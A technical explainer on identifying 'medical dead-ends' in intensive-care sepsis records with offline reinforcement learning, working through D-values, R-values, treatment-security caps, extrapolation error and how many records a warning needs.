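# Identifying medical dead-ends and treatments to avoid from hospital data

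## What is a medical dead-end, and why look for one in hospital records?

A medical dead-end is a condition in which a patient will die whatever treatment doctors give from then on. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched the records of an intensive care unit for such conditions and for the treatments that push patients towards them. They used reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may come much later. Other researchers had already used it on similar records to work out the best treatment for each patient. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues asked the narrower question of which treatments a doctor should avoid.

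### A patient with sepsis

The patients had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection goes wrong and its organs begin to fail. In *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, Gray, Chung and colleagues estimate that there were 166 million cases of sepsis and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year.

Suppose a 70-kilogram man arrives in intensive care with pneumonia, a racing pulse and falling blood pressure. Sepsis has relaxed his blood vessels, so more of his blood sits in the veins and less returns to the heart. The two main ways to raise his blood pressure are to run fluid into a vein, which refills the circulation, and to give a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that tightens the vessels. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest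 at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is about 2.1 litres for this man. If his pressure stays low, doctors then give a vasopressor, aiming for an average arterial pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury. The guidelines also call for frequent reassessment, because too little or too much fluid can cause harm.

Fluid can also harm patients with sepsis. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) explains that blood vessels leak in sepsis, and the fluid that seeps into the tissues lengthens the distance oxygen must travel from capillary to cell. The gain in blood flow often fades within an hour. The paper describes a trial in which adults with septic shock (sepsis so severe that blood pressure depends on a vasopressor) received either usual care or an aggressive protocol. The protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared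 with 2 litres under usual care, and 48.1% of them died, compared with 33%. The protocol also included vasopressors and blood transfusions, so the extra deaths cannot be attributed to fluid alone.

Vasopressors also carry risks. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) links high doses of norepinephrine to irregular heart rhythms and to too little blood reaching the limbs, and reports that each increase raises blood pressure less once the dose is high. The sickest patients also get the highest doses, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the drug causes.

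If a patient's tissues still lack blood after the first 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, the guidelines accept either liberal or restrictive use of further fluid. So this man's doctors decide again every few hours, with little evidence to guide them, and each decision changes the condition they have to treat next.

Suppose they give more fluid through the first night. His lungs fill, they triple the vasopressor dose, his kidneys fail, and he dies on the third day. At some point he may have entered a dead-end, a state in which no dose of either treatment would have saved him. This could have happened a day or more before his death, when nobody at the bedside could have recognised it.

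### Dead-ends and rescue states

In the formal definition, a state is a summary of the patient's recorded condition and treatment up to a given time. A state is a dead-end if every possible course of treatment from there ends in death with probability one. Fatemi and colleagues also define a rescue state, from which at least one course of treatment leads to recovery with probability one.

The first definition refers to "every course", while the second requires only "some course". Every state that follows a dead-end is also a dead-end, up to the death itself, and the number of steps in between can vary. Taylor Killian, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to a road in an interview for MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, where a driver is in a dead-end from the moment of the wrong turn, long before the road stops.

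A patient in a rescue state can still die. The doctors have to find the right treatment now and at each later step, and a wrong choice can take the patient out of the rescue state. Their choices may therefore decide whether the patient survives, whereas in a dead-end treatment no longer affects the outcome.

Most patients are neither certain to die nor certain to recover, as Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* points out. The best possible care might give the man with pneumonia a 70% chance of recovery. For a doctor, the useful moment is the step just before a dead-end, when some treatment could still help.

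A state is a dead-end only if death is certain whatever treatment follows. Popular accounts loosen this requirement. The same Microsoft article at one point describes a dead-end as the point at which the patient is "most likely" to die whatever happens next. A state with a 95% chance of death under the best care is not a dead-end, and treating it as one could lead to the death of the one patient in twenty who would have survived.

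The other feature is the phrase "every possible course of treatment", which in practice means every course in the model. The model of Fatemi and colleagues has 25 treatments, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It does not include antibiotics or surgery. If the man has an abscess that a surgeon could drain, and patients like him in the records seldom had that operation in time, the model might classify him as being in a dead-end even though a surgeon could get him out of it.

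Hospital records show which patients died but not which ones had reached a dead-end, because that depends on all the treatments a patient could have had, and his record contains only the ones he got. The man's chart isn't enough to tell whether less fluid on the first night would have saved him. Researchers can only infer the answer from other patients in much the same state who were treated differently.

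Fatemi and colleagues place a patient's death at the last recorded observation, which may come hours or days before biological death. Their definition includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. Such deaths are weak evidence that further treatment would have failed. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on sepsis dosing, instead leaves out admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment.

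### The patient as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning addresses problems such as inferring what would have happened if clinicians had made different treatment decisions over several days. Its terms apply fairly directly to the man in intensive care.

The 2021 paper divides time into four-hour steps. The state at each step is based on 44 items, including age, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate and kidney function, along with earlier readings and the last treatment. A neural network condenses all this into 64 numbers. An action is a treatment, here one of 25 combinations of doses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each treatment in each state. Doctors' habits amount to an unwritten policy.

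The transition probability is the chance that a patient in a given state, after a given treatment, will be in a particular state four hours later. It is a probability because two patients who look alike on the chart can respond differently to the same litre of fluid. The reward is a number that scores what happens. A common choice for sepsis is +1 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step before that. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole stay. Some researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

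A value function gives the expected return from giving a treatment in a particular state. With the rewards just described and no discounting, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of survival and a 30% chance of death, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The optimal value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return if the doctors give treatment a in state s and make the best possible choices afterwards.

Working this out by listing every future would be hopeless, because 25 treatments at each of 18 steps over three days make 25 to the 18th power possible courses. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the list by looking only one step ahead:

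$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here T is the transition probability, s′ is a possible next state, r is the reward for moving to that state, and a′ is a treatment the doctors could give next. The value of a treatment is the immediate reward plus the value of the best treatment available in the next state, averaged over the states the first treatment may lead to.

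On the man's first night, with γ equal to 1, more fluid has a 60% chance of leading to a better state, worth 0.8 under the best later care, and a 40% chance of leading to a worse one, worth −0.5. The value of more fluid is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.28. If a vasopressor has a 70% chance of leading to the better state and a 30% chance of leading to the worse one, its value is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.41, and a program looking for the best treatment would pick the vasopressor.

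These sums need transition probabilities, which nobody knows for septic patients, but Q-learning doesn't require them. The program starts with arbitrary guesses for the values and goes through the recorded steps one at a time. Each step consists of a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state. The program adds the reward to its current guess for the best treatment in the next state, then moves its old guess part of the way towards that total. If the guess for fluid is 0.10, the reward is 0, the next state's best guess is 0.80 and the program moves a tenth of the way, the new guess is 0.17. Over many patients, the good and bad responses to fluid average out, and the guesses approach the values in the Bellman equation.

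With 44 measurements per patient, no two states are exactly the same, so a table of values will not work. Instead, a neural network estimates the value of each treatment in a given state from similar states and treatments. This lets the program work on new patients and estimate values for treatments that no similar patient ever received.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

A program learning chess can correct an overrated move by playing it, losing and lowering its estimate. Hospitals can't let a program test treatments on patients this way, so it has to learn the long-run consequences of treatments from a fixed set of past records. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

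The records usually come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) provides anonymised data on more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV*, covers more than 65,000 intensive-care patients and more than 200,000 emergency patients at the same hospital.

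A small weakness of Q-learning becomes serious when it works offline. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over all treatments in the next state, including those that doctors never gave there. Suppose doctors used only 4 of the 25 combinations in some state, so the network's estimates for the other 21 are guesses. If all 21 have a true value of 0.3 and the guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest guess will average about 0.49. The maximum selects the treatment that the network overestimates most, and Q-learning passes the inflated value back to the state four hours earlier, and from there to the one before.

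This is extrapolation error, and it usually makes the estimates too high. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) identifies the overvaluing of treatments absent from the data as a central difficulty of offline learning. More records of the same kind would not fix it, because if doctors never give a treatment in some state, the records contain no evidence about its effects there. The two standard remedies are to penalise the estimates for unrecorded treatments or to limit how far the learned policy can stray from what doctors did. Both involve a trade-off. According to *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy that copies doctors ignores how their patients fared, while one that pursues the highest value drifts towards treatments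 that cannot be checked against the records.

### From the best treatment to the ones to avoid

Most work on sepsis has tried to find the best treatment despite this difficulty. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician" of Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, from 2018, which learned doses of fluid and vasopressor from intensive-care records. Later papers have kept to its set-up. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* follows its selection of patients and uses a grid of 25 doses, and *medR* (2026) uses a five-by-five grid to learn optimal doses from MIMIC-IV. Hiroto and colleagues discuss a similar study of vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when norepinephrine is not enough. The learned strategy added it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors had waited until about 0.37.

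The idea of looking for dead-ends came from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied such programs in Atari's *Montezuma's Revenge* and other tests. A program may keep playing for a long time after a fatal move, wasting a great deal of training in positions it has already lost. They proposed capping how often the program tries moves that lead into such positions.

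Two years later, the medical paper applied the idea to hospital records, where there is no exploration and the concern is patients' safety. It argues that doctors can't identify the best treatment for a patient's state without knowing how all the alternatives turn out, including everything that might be done afterwards. But evidence that similar patients received a treatment and mostly died may be enough to advise against it, even if the best treatment remains unknown.

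This appealing argument does not quite match the definition of a dead-end. Patients may have died after a treatment because doctors handled the following days badly, but in a dead-end no care during those days would have saved them. To tell these cases apart, the program still needs some estimate of the best care that could have followed. That estimate brings back the maximum in the Bellman equation, so the program must again consider treatments that nobody gave.

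## How can a learned value measure the chance that death is unavoidable?

Hospital records do not mark dead-ends, so Fatemi and colleagues look for them by changing the reward. An ordinary optimal value, such as the 0.41 for the vasopressor on the man's first night, is an average of scores and means little to a clinician. If the only score is −1 for a death, solving the same Bellman equation gives a probability.

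### One reward for death, another for recovery

The theory starts from a Markov decision process, a set of states and treatments with their transition probabilities and rewards. Fatemi and colleagues make two copies that differ only in their rewards. In the death process, the program receives −1 when a patient dies. In the recovery process, it receives +1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive. Each process gives a reward of 0 at all other steps and does not discount later rewards, so γ is 1.

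In the death process, the rewards over a patient's stay add up to −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The expected return is therefore minus the probability of death. If 30 patients in 100 die, for example, it is −0.30. The optimal value assumes the best possible care afterwards, so the D-value, Q_D*(s, a), is minus the lowest achievable probability of death after doctors give treatment a in state s. The R-value, Q_R*(s, a), is the highest achievable probability of recovery after the same treatment. D-values range from −1 to 0 and R-values from 0 to 1.

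The value can be read as a probability only if later deaths are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death at the end of three days (18 steps) would count as about −0.84. A patient certain to die then would have the same value as one with an 84% chance of dying in the next four hours. Without discounting, a dead-end has a value of −1 no matter when the death comes.

Q-learning needs no change for this reward. Each recorded death pulls the value of the last treatment towards −1, and over many passes through the records this lowers the values of earlier and earlier states.

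The Bellman equation takes the maximum over treatments, so the program passes back only the value of the best treatment in each state. If 24 of the 25 treatments have a value of −1 and the other has a value of −0.10, the program passes back −0.10, because doctors who chose well could still save nine patients in ten. It passes back −1 only when every treatment is fatal.

### The three parts of a D-value

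Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for any treatment in any state, the lowest achievable risk of death is the sum of three probabilities:

$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

P_D is the chance that the treatment takes the patient into a dead-end at the next step. F_D is the chance that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the chance that the patient avoids both for now but dies later, even though the doctors make the best possible choice every time. This includes deaths from bad luck, such as a poor response to the right drug.

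This follows from dividing the possible next states into four kinds. If the next state is a dead-end, the reward is 0 and the best value there is −1, so the dead-ends together contribute −P_D. If the patient dies, the reward is −1 and nothing follows, which contributes −F_D. Recovery contributes 0. From any other state, the best value is minus the lowest probability of death from there, and those states together contribute −M_D.

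The derivation relies on a lemma that a state is a dead-end exactly when every treatment in it has a D-value of −1. If all courses of treatment end in death, every return is −1, and so is every average of returns. Conversely, suppose every treatment in a state has a D-value of −1. A D-value is an average over possible next states, none of which can contribute less than −1, so it equals −1 only if every next state contributes exactly −1. This means that the patient either dies at once or arrives in a state where every treatment again has a D-value of −1. The same argument applies to each later state, so no course of treatment ever reaches recovery.

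This chain reaches a death only if the stay ends. This also matters for learning, because without discounting the Bellman equation can have more than one solution if a stay never ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows this for planning problems, in which the transition probabilities are known and the aim is to reach a goal. For example, if doctors could only keep a patient in exactly the same state for ever, the equation would require only that the state's value equal itself. A value of −1 would satisfy this as well as 0 does, although the patient never dies. Intensive-care records don't have this problem because they all end, in this case after at most 72 hours.

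The identity also shows that −Q_D can be larger than the chance that death is unavoidable. For a given treatment at a given step, that chance is P_D + F_D, while −Q_D also includes M_D. Killian and colleagues therefore write −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D. A D-value of −0.28 might belong to a treatment that sends 28% of patients into a dead-end, or to one that sends none there but leaves them all with a 28% risk later on.

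The ambiguity disappears only when the value is −1. A patient with that value will die even under the best care, so his next state is either death or, by definition, a dead-end, and M_D is zero.

### An example with two treatments

Suppose a patient's doctors can choose between two treatments. Treatment A leads to a dead-end half the time and otherwise to recovery. Treatment B kills the patient at once in 10% of cases, and otherwise leads to a state from which the best care saves 80% of patients.

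For A, P_D is 0.50 and the other two terms are zero, so the lowest achievable risk of death is 0.50 and the D-value is −0.50. For B, P_D is zero and F_D is 0.10. The remaining 90% of patients face a 20% risk under the best care, so M_D is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The lowest achievable risk is 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the D-value is −0.28.

B is the safer treatment, even though only B can kill the patient immediately. A method based only on the next four hours would rate A as safer. Fatemi and colleagues similarly criticize supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict recorded outcomes, because training on immediate outcomes misses the long-run consequences that a value function includes.

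### Treatment security and the cap

The next step turns the D-value into a rule for choosing treatments. Fatemi and colleagues call the rule treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ:

$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1 - \lambda$$

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or death 80% of the time in that state, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues first proposed this condition in their 2019 work on game-playing programs.

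Nobody can apply the condition directly to patients, because that would take a complete list of dead-ends and all the transition probabilities. The D-value gets round this. Since M_D is a probability and can't be negative, −Q_D* is always at least P_D + F_D. It follows that any policy satisfies the condition, for every λ at once, if it obeys a simple cap:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the patient's best chance of survival after the treatment. Under the cap, the probability that doctors give the treatment is no higher than that chance.

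In the example, the caps are 0.50 for A and 0.72 for B. The security condition alone would allow B up to 0.90 of the time, since 10% of patients die or reach a dead-end at this step. B's cap is lower by 0.18, which is M_D. Keeping to the cap is enough to satisfy the security condition, but the cap is stricter than necessary when much of the risk comes from later steps.

Theorem 1 includes these results and matching results for recovery. P_R is the chance that the treatment takes the patient into a rescue state, and F_R is the chance that the patient recovers immediately.

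| | Death | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | T1: P_D + F_D = 1 exactly when Q_D* = −1 | T2: P_R + F_R = 1 exactly when Q_R* = 1 |
| Threshold | T3: there is a number δ_D between −1 and 0 such that Q_D* ≥ δ_D for every treatment in every state, except where P_D + F_D = 1 | T4: there is a number δ_R between 0 and 1 such that Q_R* ≤ δ_R for every treatment in every state, except where P_R + F_R = 1 |
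| Choice | T5: if π ≤ 1 + Q_D* and P_D + F_D ≥ λ, then π ≤ 1 − λ | T6: if π ≥ Q_R* and P_R + F_R ≥ λ, then π ≥ λ |

T1 and T2 follow from the lemma about dead-ends, its counterpart for rescue states, and a third lemma that describes both kinds of state by where treatments lead. A state is a dead-end if P_D + F_D equals 1 for every treatment, and a rescue state if P_R + F_R equals 1 for at least one. Fatemi and colleagues use T3 to detect dead-ends, T4 to confirm them, and T5, the security guarantee, to guide treatment.

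### The R-value repeats the D-value

Fatemi and colleagues train one neural network to estimate D-values and another to estimate R-values, and they treat agreement between the two as confirmation. They describe 1 + Q_D* as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome". That is also what an R-value measures, but the paper never sets the two equal. The step takes one line. If every stay ends in either death or discharge, the chances of the two add up to 1 under any course of care, and the care that makes death least likely also makes discharge most likely. Hence

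$$Q_R^*(s,a) = 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

In the example, A has a D-value of −0.50 and an R-value of 0.50, while B has −0.28 and 0.72. Each R-value is one plus the D-value, so the R-values add no information once the true D-values are known. Earlier planning research by Kolobov and colleagues also used a single value, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. They define a dead end as a state where this probability is zero, and note that one minus the probability is the smallest risk of running into a dead end.

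Even the common sepsis reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death, gives the lowest risk of death if it is not discounted. The man's vasopressor had a value of 0.41, which means a 70.5% chance of survival and a lowest risk of death of 29.5%. More fluid had a value of 0.28, which means a lowest risk of 36%. Splitting the reward in two makes this risk easier to read.

The equation fails if a stay can end in a third way. According to Microsoft's article, the framework could include other final states, such as a draw in chess, but the sepsis work uses only two. If the records treated transfer to another hospital as a separate outcome, 1 + Q_D* would count it as a success, but Q_R* would not.

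With only two outcomes, the second network can still serve as a check on estimation error. If the networks give a D-value of −0.30 and an R-value of 0.85 for the same treatment, the first implies a best survival chance of 70% and the second 85%, so at least one is wrong. Correct values would differ by exactly 1, as do the paired thresholds that Fatemi and colleagues apply to patients, −0.25 with 0.75 and −0.15 with 0.85. In a test on a simulated game, Killian and colleagues average Q_D with Q_R − 1, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale.

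Agreement between the two networks is a limited check, though, because they learn from the same patients with the same algorithm. Fatemi and colleagues warn that the usual overestimation will often push both values above the truth. A D-value that is too high understates the risk of death, and an R-value that is too high overstates the chance of recovery. If the true risk is 60%, the networks could settle on −0.40 and 0.60, which agree perfectly but are both wrong. The check does help against errors that differ between the networks, such as those from random starting weights.

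### What the cap allows and forbids

The cap behaves oddly in several situations that the paper does not work through. The simplest is a dead-end, where every D-value is −1 and so every cap is 0. No policy can comply, because the probabilities of all the actions, including doing nothing, must add up to 1. On a conference poster about the method, Fatemi and colleagues say that it isn't possible to secure every policy, but they don't explain why.

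No policy can comply with the cap in a dead-end, but this does no harm because the choice of treatment no longer matters. Compliance can also be impossible shortly before a dead-end, when the choice does matter. If each of 25 treatments offers a 3% chance of survival, the caps add up to 0.75, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. A policy can comply only if the chances of survival average at least 4% across 25 treatments, or at least 50% across two.

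In the two-treatment example, the caps add up to 1.22, so some policies do comply, but all of them are worse than always giving B. Doctors may choose B at most 72% of the time, so they have to give A to at least 28% of patients. The risk of death is then at least 0.28 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.28, or about 34%, compared with 28% if everyone received B. The security condition without the cap has the same defect in a milder form. B kills 10% of patients at once, so doctors may give it at most 90% of the time and must give A to the rest.

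This happens because the condition compares each treatment with certain survival and ignores the alternatives. If a treatment kills 10% of patients at once and the only alternative makes death unavoidable for 50%, the doctor should always give the first.

The condition also caps each treatment separately, which can make it too lenient. Suppose that in some state, five neighbouring doses each send 80% of patients into a dead-end, while the other 20 doses are harmless. Each of the five has a cap of 0.20. A policy that chooses each of them a fifth of the time satisfies every cap, yet 80% of its patients enter a dead-end. Dividing the doses more finely loosens the rule further, even though the risk to patients is the same.

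The rule "at most one time in five" has meaning only over many patients in the same state, because doctors either give a single patient the treatment or they don't. Suppose 1,000 such patients could have a treatment with a 10% risk of death. The rule would still let doctors give 200 of them a treatment with an 80% risk, and about 240 patients would then die instead of 100. It would be hard to justify this to the 200. The rule fits the game-playing program better, because retrying a risky move can correct a wrong estimate while the program is still learning, and a lost game wastes only time.

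T6 has the opposite problem. It applies to policies that choose each treatment at least as often as its R-value. In the example, a policy would have to choose A with probability at least 0.50 and B with probability at least 0.72, which is impossible because the two sum to more than 1. The same conflict arises for a patient in a good state if several treatments each lead to certain recovery, since the policy would have to choose each of them every time. Microsoft's article presents T6 as a guarantee that the patient stays in a rescue state when possible, but that guarantee can hold only where a single treatment qualifies.

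These defects concern the rule for choosing treatments and do not affect the D-value as a measure of risk. In the sepsis study, Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag when the estimated values fall below fixed thresholds, instead of applying the cap. The security guarantee in T5 therefore does not carry over to the flags, and the parts of the theorem relevant to them are T3 and T4.

### Where the threshold lies

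T3 guarantees that some threshold separates the treatments that make death certain from all the others. The reason is simple. If there are finitely many states and treatments, there are finitely many D-values. Strike out those equal to −1, and the lowest one left can serve as the threshold. (The printed proof takes the extreme over every treatment in every state that is not a dead-end. That goes wrong if one of those treatments leads to a dead-end with certainty, but leaving such treatments out repairs it.)

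The theorem doesn't give a value for this threshold, which could be anywhere above −1. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge in the proof that it might be very close to −1. If even one patient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving under the best care, the threshold has to be −0.999 or lower. A network whose estimates are off by 0.05 cannot distinguish that patient from one whose death is unavoidable. A practical threshold therefore has to be much higher, so it flags some patients who could still live.

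For real patients, a threshold may not exist. The theorem covers a finite set of states, but the sepsis model describes a patient by 64 numbers that can vary continuously. In a footnote, Fatemi and colleagues say that the results extend to this case if integrals replace the sums. That works for the averages in the Bellman equation but not for T3, because infinitely many D-values above −1 may come arbitrarily close to −1. If patients' best chances of survival fall gradually from 5% to 1% to 0.01% and on towards zero, no threshold above −1 separates the dead-ends from the rest.

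T4 is less helpful than its use in the method suggests. Its threshold separates certain recovery from everything else, so a patient with a 95% chance of recovery may fall below it, just as a dying patient does. An R-value above the threshold rules out a dead-end, but one below it shows only that recovery is not guaranteed. A very low R-value is strong evidence of a dead-end because the true R-value in a dead-end is 0, which does not depend on T4.

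Fatemi and colleagues tested the thresholds in a small game called Life-Gate, in which a player moves around a grid, trying to reach a "life gate" and avoid the "death gates". One zone consists entirely of dead-ends. Whatever the player does there, it moves one square towards a death gate with probability 70% at each step and otherwise stays put. In some areas outside the zone, a drift pushes the player the same way 40% of the time. The player sees only its position, so it can spend many steps in the dead-end zone with no sign that death is unavoidable.

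The researchers ran Q-learning on the death and recovery processes and stopped before the values had fully settled. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 then separated most dead-ends from the other squares. The thresholds missed some dead-ends along the top row, and the recovery values wrongly marked one corner as dangerous. The researchers suggested that a looser threshold of −0.2 could give a warning while the player still had a chance.

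In the game, the learned values approach −1 in the dead-end zone, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers designed the map, they could see which squares were dead-ends and judge whether −0.7 was the right cutoff. Hospital records don't show which patient states are dead-ends, so the cutoff can't be checked this way.

### When the estimates are wrong

The results so far concern true D-values, and a program has only estimates. Proposition 1 sets out conditions under which the cap still guarantees treatment security when estimates, written Q_D without the star, replace the true values:

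1. In every dead-end, the estimate for every treatment is exactly −1.
2. Everywhere else, the estimate for a treatment is no higher than the one-step look-ahead, meaning the immediate reward plus the best estimate in the next state, averaged over possible next states.
3. No estimate is above 0.

Because the dead-ends have estimates of −1, the look-ahead for a treatment equals −(P_D + F_D) minus a remainder, which cannot be negative because no estimate is above 0. The treatment's estimate is no higher than the look-ahead, so it is at most −(P_D + F_D), and the cap works as before. The estimates outside the dead-ends can be far from the truth, provided they are too low rather than too high.

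The last condition is easy to enforce, since the program can clip every estimate to the range from −1 to 0. The other two are harder to meet with hospital records. Fatemi and colleagues say that the look-ahead condition needs further scrutiny when a neural network produces the estimates, and that it fails if the network overestimates the value of any treatment. Extrapolation error tends to cause such overestimates.

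The condition on dead-ends is also hard to meet because the true value there is −1, the lowest possible. Once the program clips its estimates, every remaining error is upward. Suppose the estimates for the 25 treatments in a dead-end are too high by independent amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The average estimate is −0.9, but the program passes back the highest, which averages about −0.81. That value implies that a patient whose death is unavoidable can be saved about one time in five. The condition therefore fails in dead-ends whose treatments the records cover poorly, and no one can look up which those are.

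Fatemi and colleagues work out what happens if the estimates in dead-ends reach only −(1 − ε) instead of −1. The guarantee weakens, with the cap on a treatment's share of choices rising from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. If ε is 0.2, a treatment that leads to a dead-end 80% of the time can make up as much as 36% of choices instead of 20%. They suggest stricter thresholds as a remedy, but choosing them well would require some idea of ε, which the records don't include.

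A program could avoid much of this trouble by estimating the value of the doctors' own policy instead of the best possible one. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the true value of any policy, including the doctors', satisfies the look-ahead condition. The value of the doctors' policy also meets the other two conditions, because patients in a dead-end die under every policy and the death process never gives a positive reward. To estimate this value, the program uses the treatments that patients actually received next instead of taking the maximum over all 25, so it no longer has to guess about treatments that nobody gave.

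If the value were instead learned for the care doctors usually give, −1 would mean only that patients always die under that care, not that death is unavoidable. In the two-treatment example, suppose the best care would save 80% of patients after B, but doctors' usual care saves only half. Under usual care, the risk of death with B is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.50 for A. B then looks like the worse treatment because of the care that followed it.

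An ordinary mortality score has the same limitation. A program that learns from records to predict whether a patient will eventually die, given his state and his latest treatment, estimates the risk under the doctors' usual care. The D-value differs because it takes the maximum over later treatments. Without that maximum, Dead-end Discovery would be a mortality predictor trained with reinforcement learning. But the maximum also makes the method depend on estimates for treatments that the records seldom or never show.

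Fatemi and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Proposition 1, arguing that learning what to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning the best treatment. Only the values of dead-ends have to be exactly right, and these don't depend on the values of any other states, because every state that follows a dead-end is a dead-end or a death. The program can estimate the other values roughly. The argument applies at least to a program that stores each value separately and starts them all at −1. Such a program would satisfy the look-ahead condition from the beginning but, as Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge, it would also assume that every treatment missing from the records leads to certain death.

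## Is it easier to learn what to avoid than what to do?

Learning what to avoid may be easier because a run of deaths among similar patients could be enough to advise against a treatment, even if nobody knows the best one. Taylor Killian told MIT News that this approach is more statistically efficient and takes less data.

Fatemi and colleagues go further and call learning what to avoid an exponentially smaller problem, because only the values of dead-ends have to be exact. The best first treatment depends on every possible course of treatment that could follow, and the number of courses grows 25-fold at every step.

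The paper's appendix limits this claim to a program that keeps its values in a table, with every value starting at −1. The discussion section repeats the claim without these conditions, although the sepsis study estimates its values with neural networks rather than a table.

### What the exponential saving leaves out

The comparison counts courses of treatment, whereas Q-learning stores one value for each treatment in each state. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) sorted the conditions of septic patients into 750 groups, which with 25 treatments makes a table of 18,750 values. If 40 of the groups were dead-ends, they would account for 1,000 of the values. Learning only those 1,000 would be a useful saving, but not an exponential one. The table does grow exponentially if every sequence of treatments leads to its own state, but then so does the part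 that holds dead-ends, because a dying patient can also receive any of 25 treatments at each step.

A deeper problem is that if every value starts at −1, the dead-ends already have the correct value before the program reads any records. The security guarantee then holds only because the cap for every treatment is zero and the program forbids everything. The records can only raise values from there. When a patient recovers, the value of the last treatment rises towards 0, and further passes through the records raise the values of earlier treatments. The program therefore learns from survivors which treatments are not fatal, which is the positive evidence that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

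If the values started at 0, the program would learn from the deaths in the records. But it passes back the value of the best treatment in each state, so a single treatment that no doctor ever gave there would keep its 0 and hide the fatal results of the other 24. Under either starting value, the program's rating of a state depends on the values assumed for treatments missing from the records.

Methods for finding the best treatment use a milder form of the same pessimistic assumption. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, lowers the reward for any recorded treatment that lies far from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. On the Boston sepsis records, the standard method without this penalty largely copied the doctors. The penalised version chose treatments that scored slightly higher than the doctors' on its own learned values, which were the only measure of the gain.

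### How many records a warning needs

Killian's claim about data is more modest, and some theory supports it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, argue that finding safe actions is fundamentally easier than finding the best one. They imagine a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally damage the player. If no damage is acceptable, one incident is enough to rule out a machine, and a player needs 20 plays on average to detect a machine that does damage 5% of the time.

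That reasoning fails in intensive care, where some patients die after every treatment and a single death condemns nothing. For cases in which some damage is tolerable, Castellano and colleagues use a test that keeps counting until the evidence is strong enough. If μ is the lowest death rate that counts as unacceptable and μ − ε is an acceptable one, the average number of uses needed to expose a bad treatment is at most about

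$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\,\mu-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here α is the chance of condemning an acceptable treatment, and kl measures how quickly records with one death rate become distinguishable from records with the other. With α at 2%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Unacceptable death rate | Acceptable death rate | Recorded uses needed, on average |
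|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 12 |
| 25% | 15% | about 120 |
| 20% | 18% | about 3,000 |

A dozen similar patients can show that a treatment is usually fatal. Ranking two treatments with survival rates of 80% and 82% takes far more patients, because both rates are unknown. The usual sample-size calculation gives about 8,000 patients on each treatment for a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 2.5% risk of wrongly concluding that a particular one is better when they are equal.

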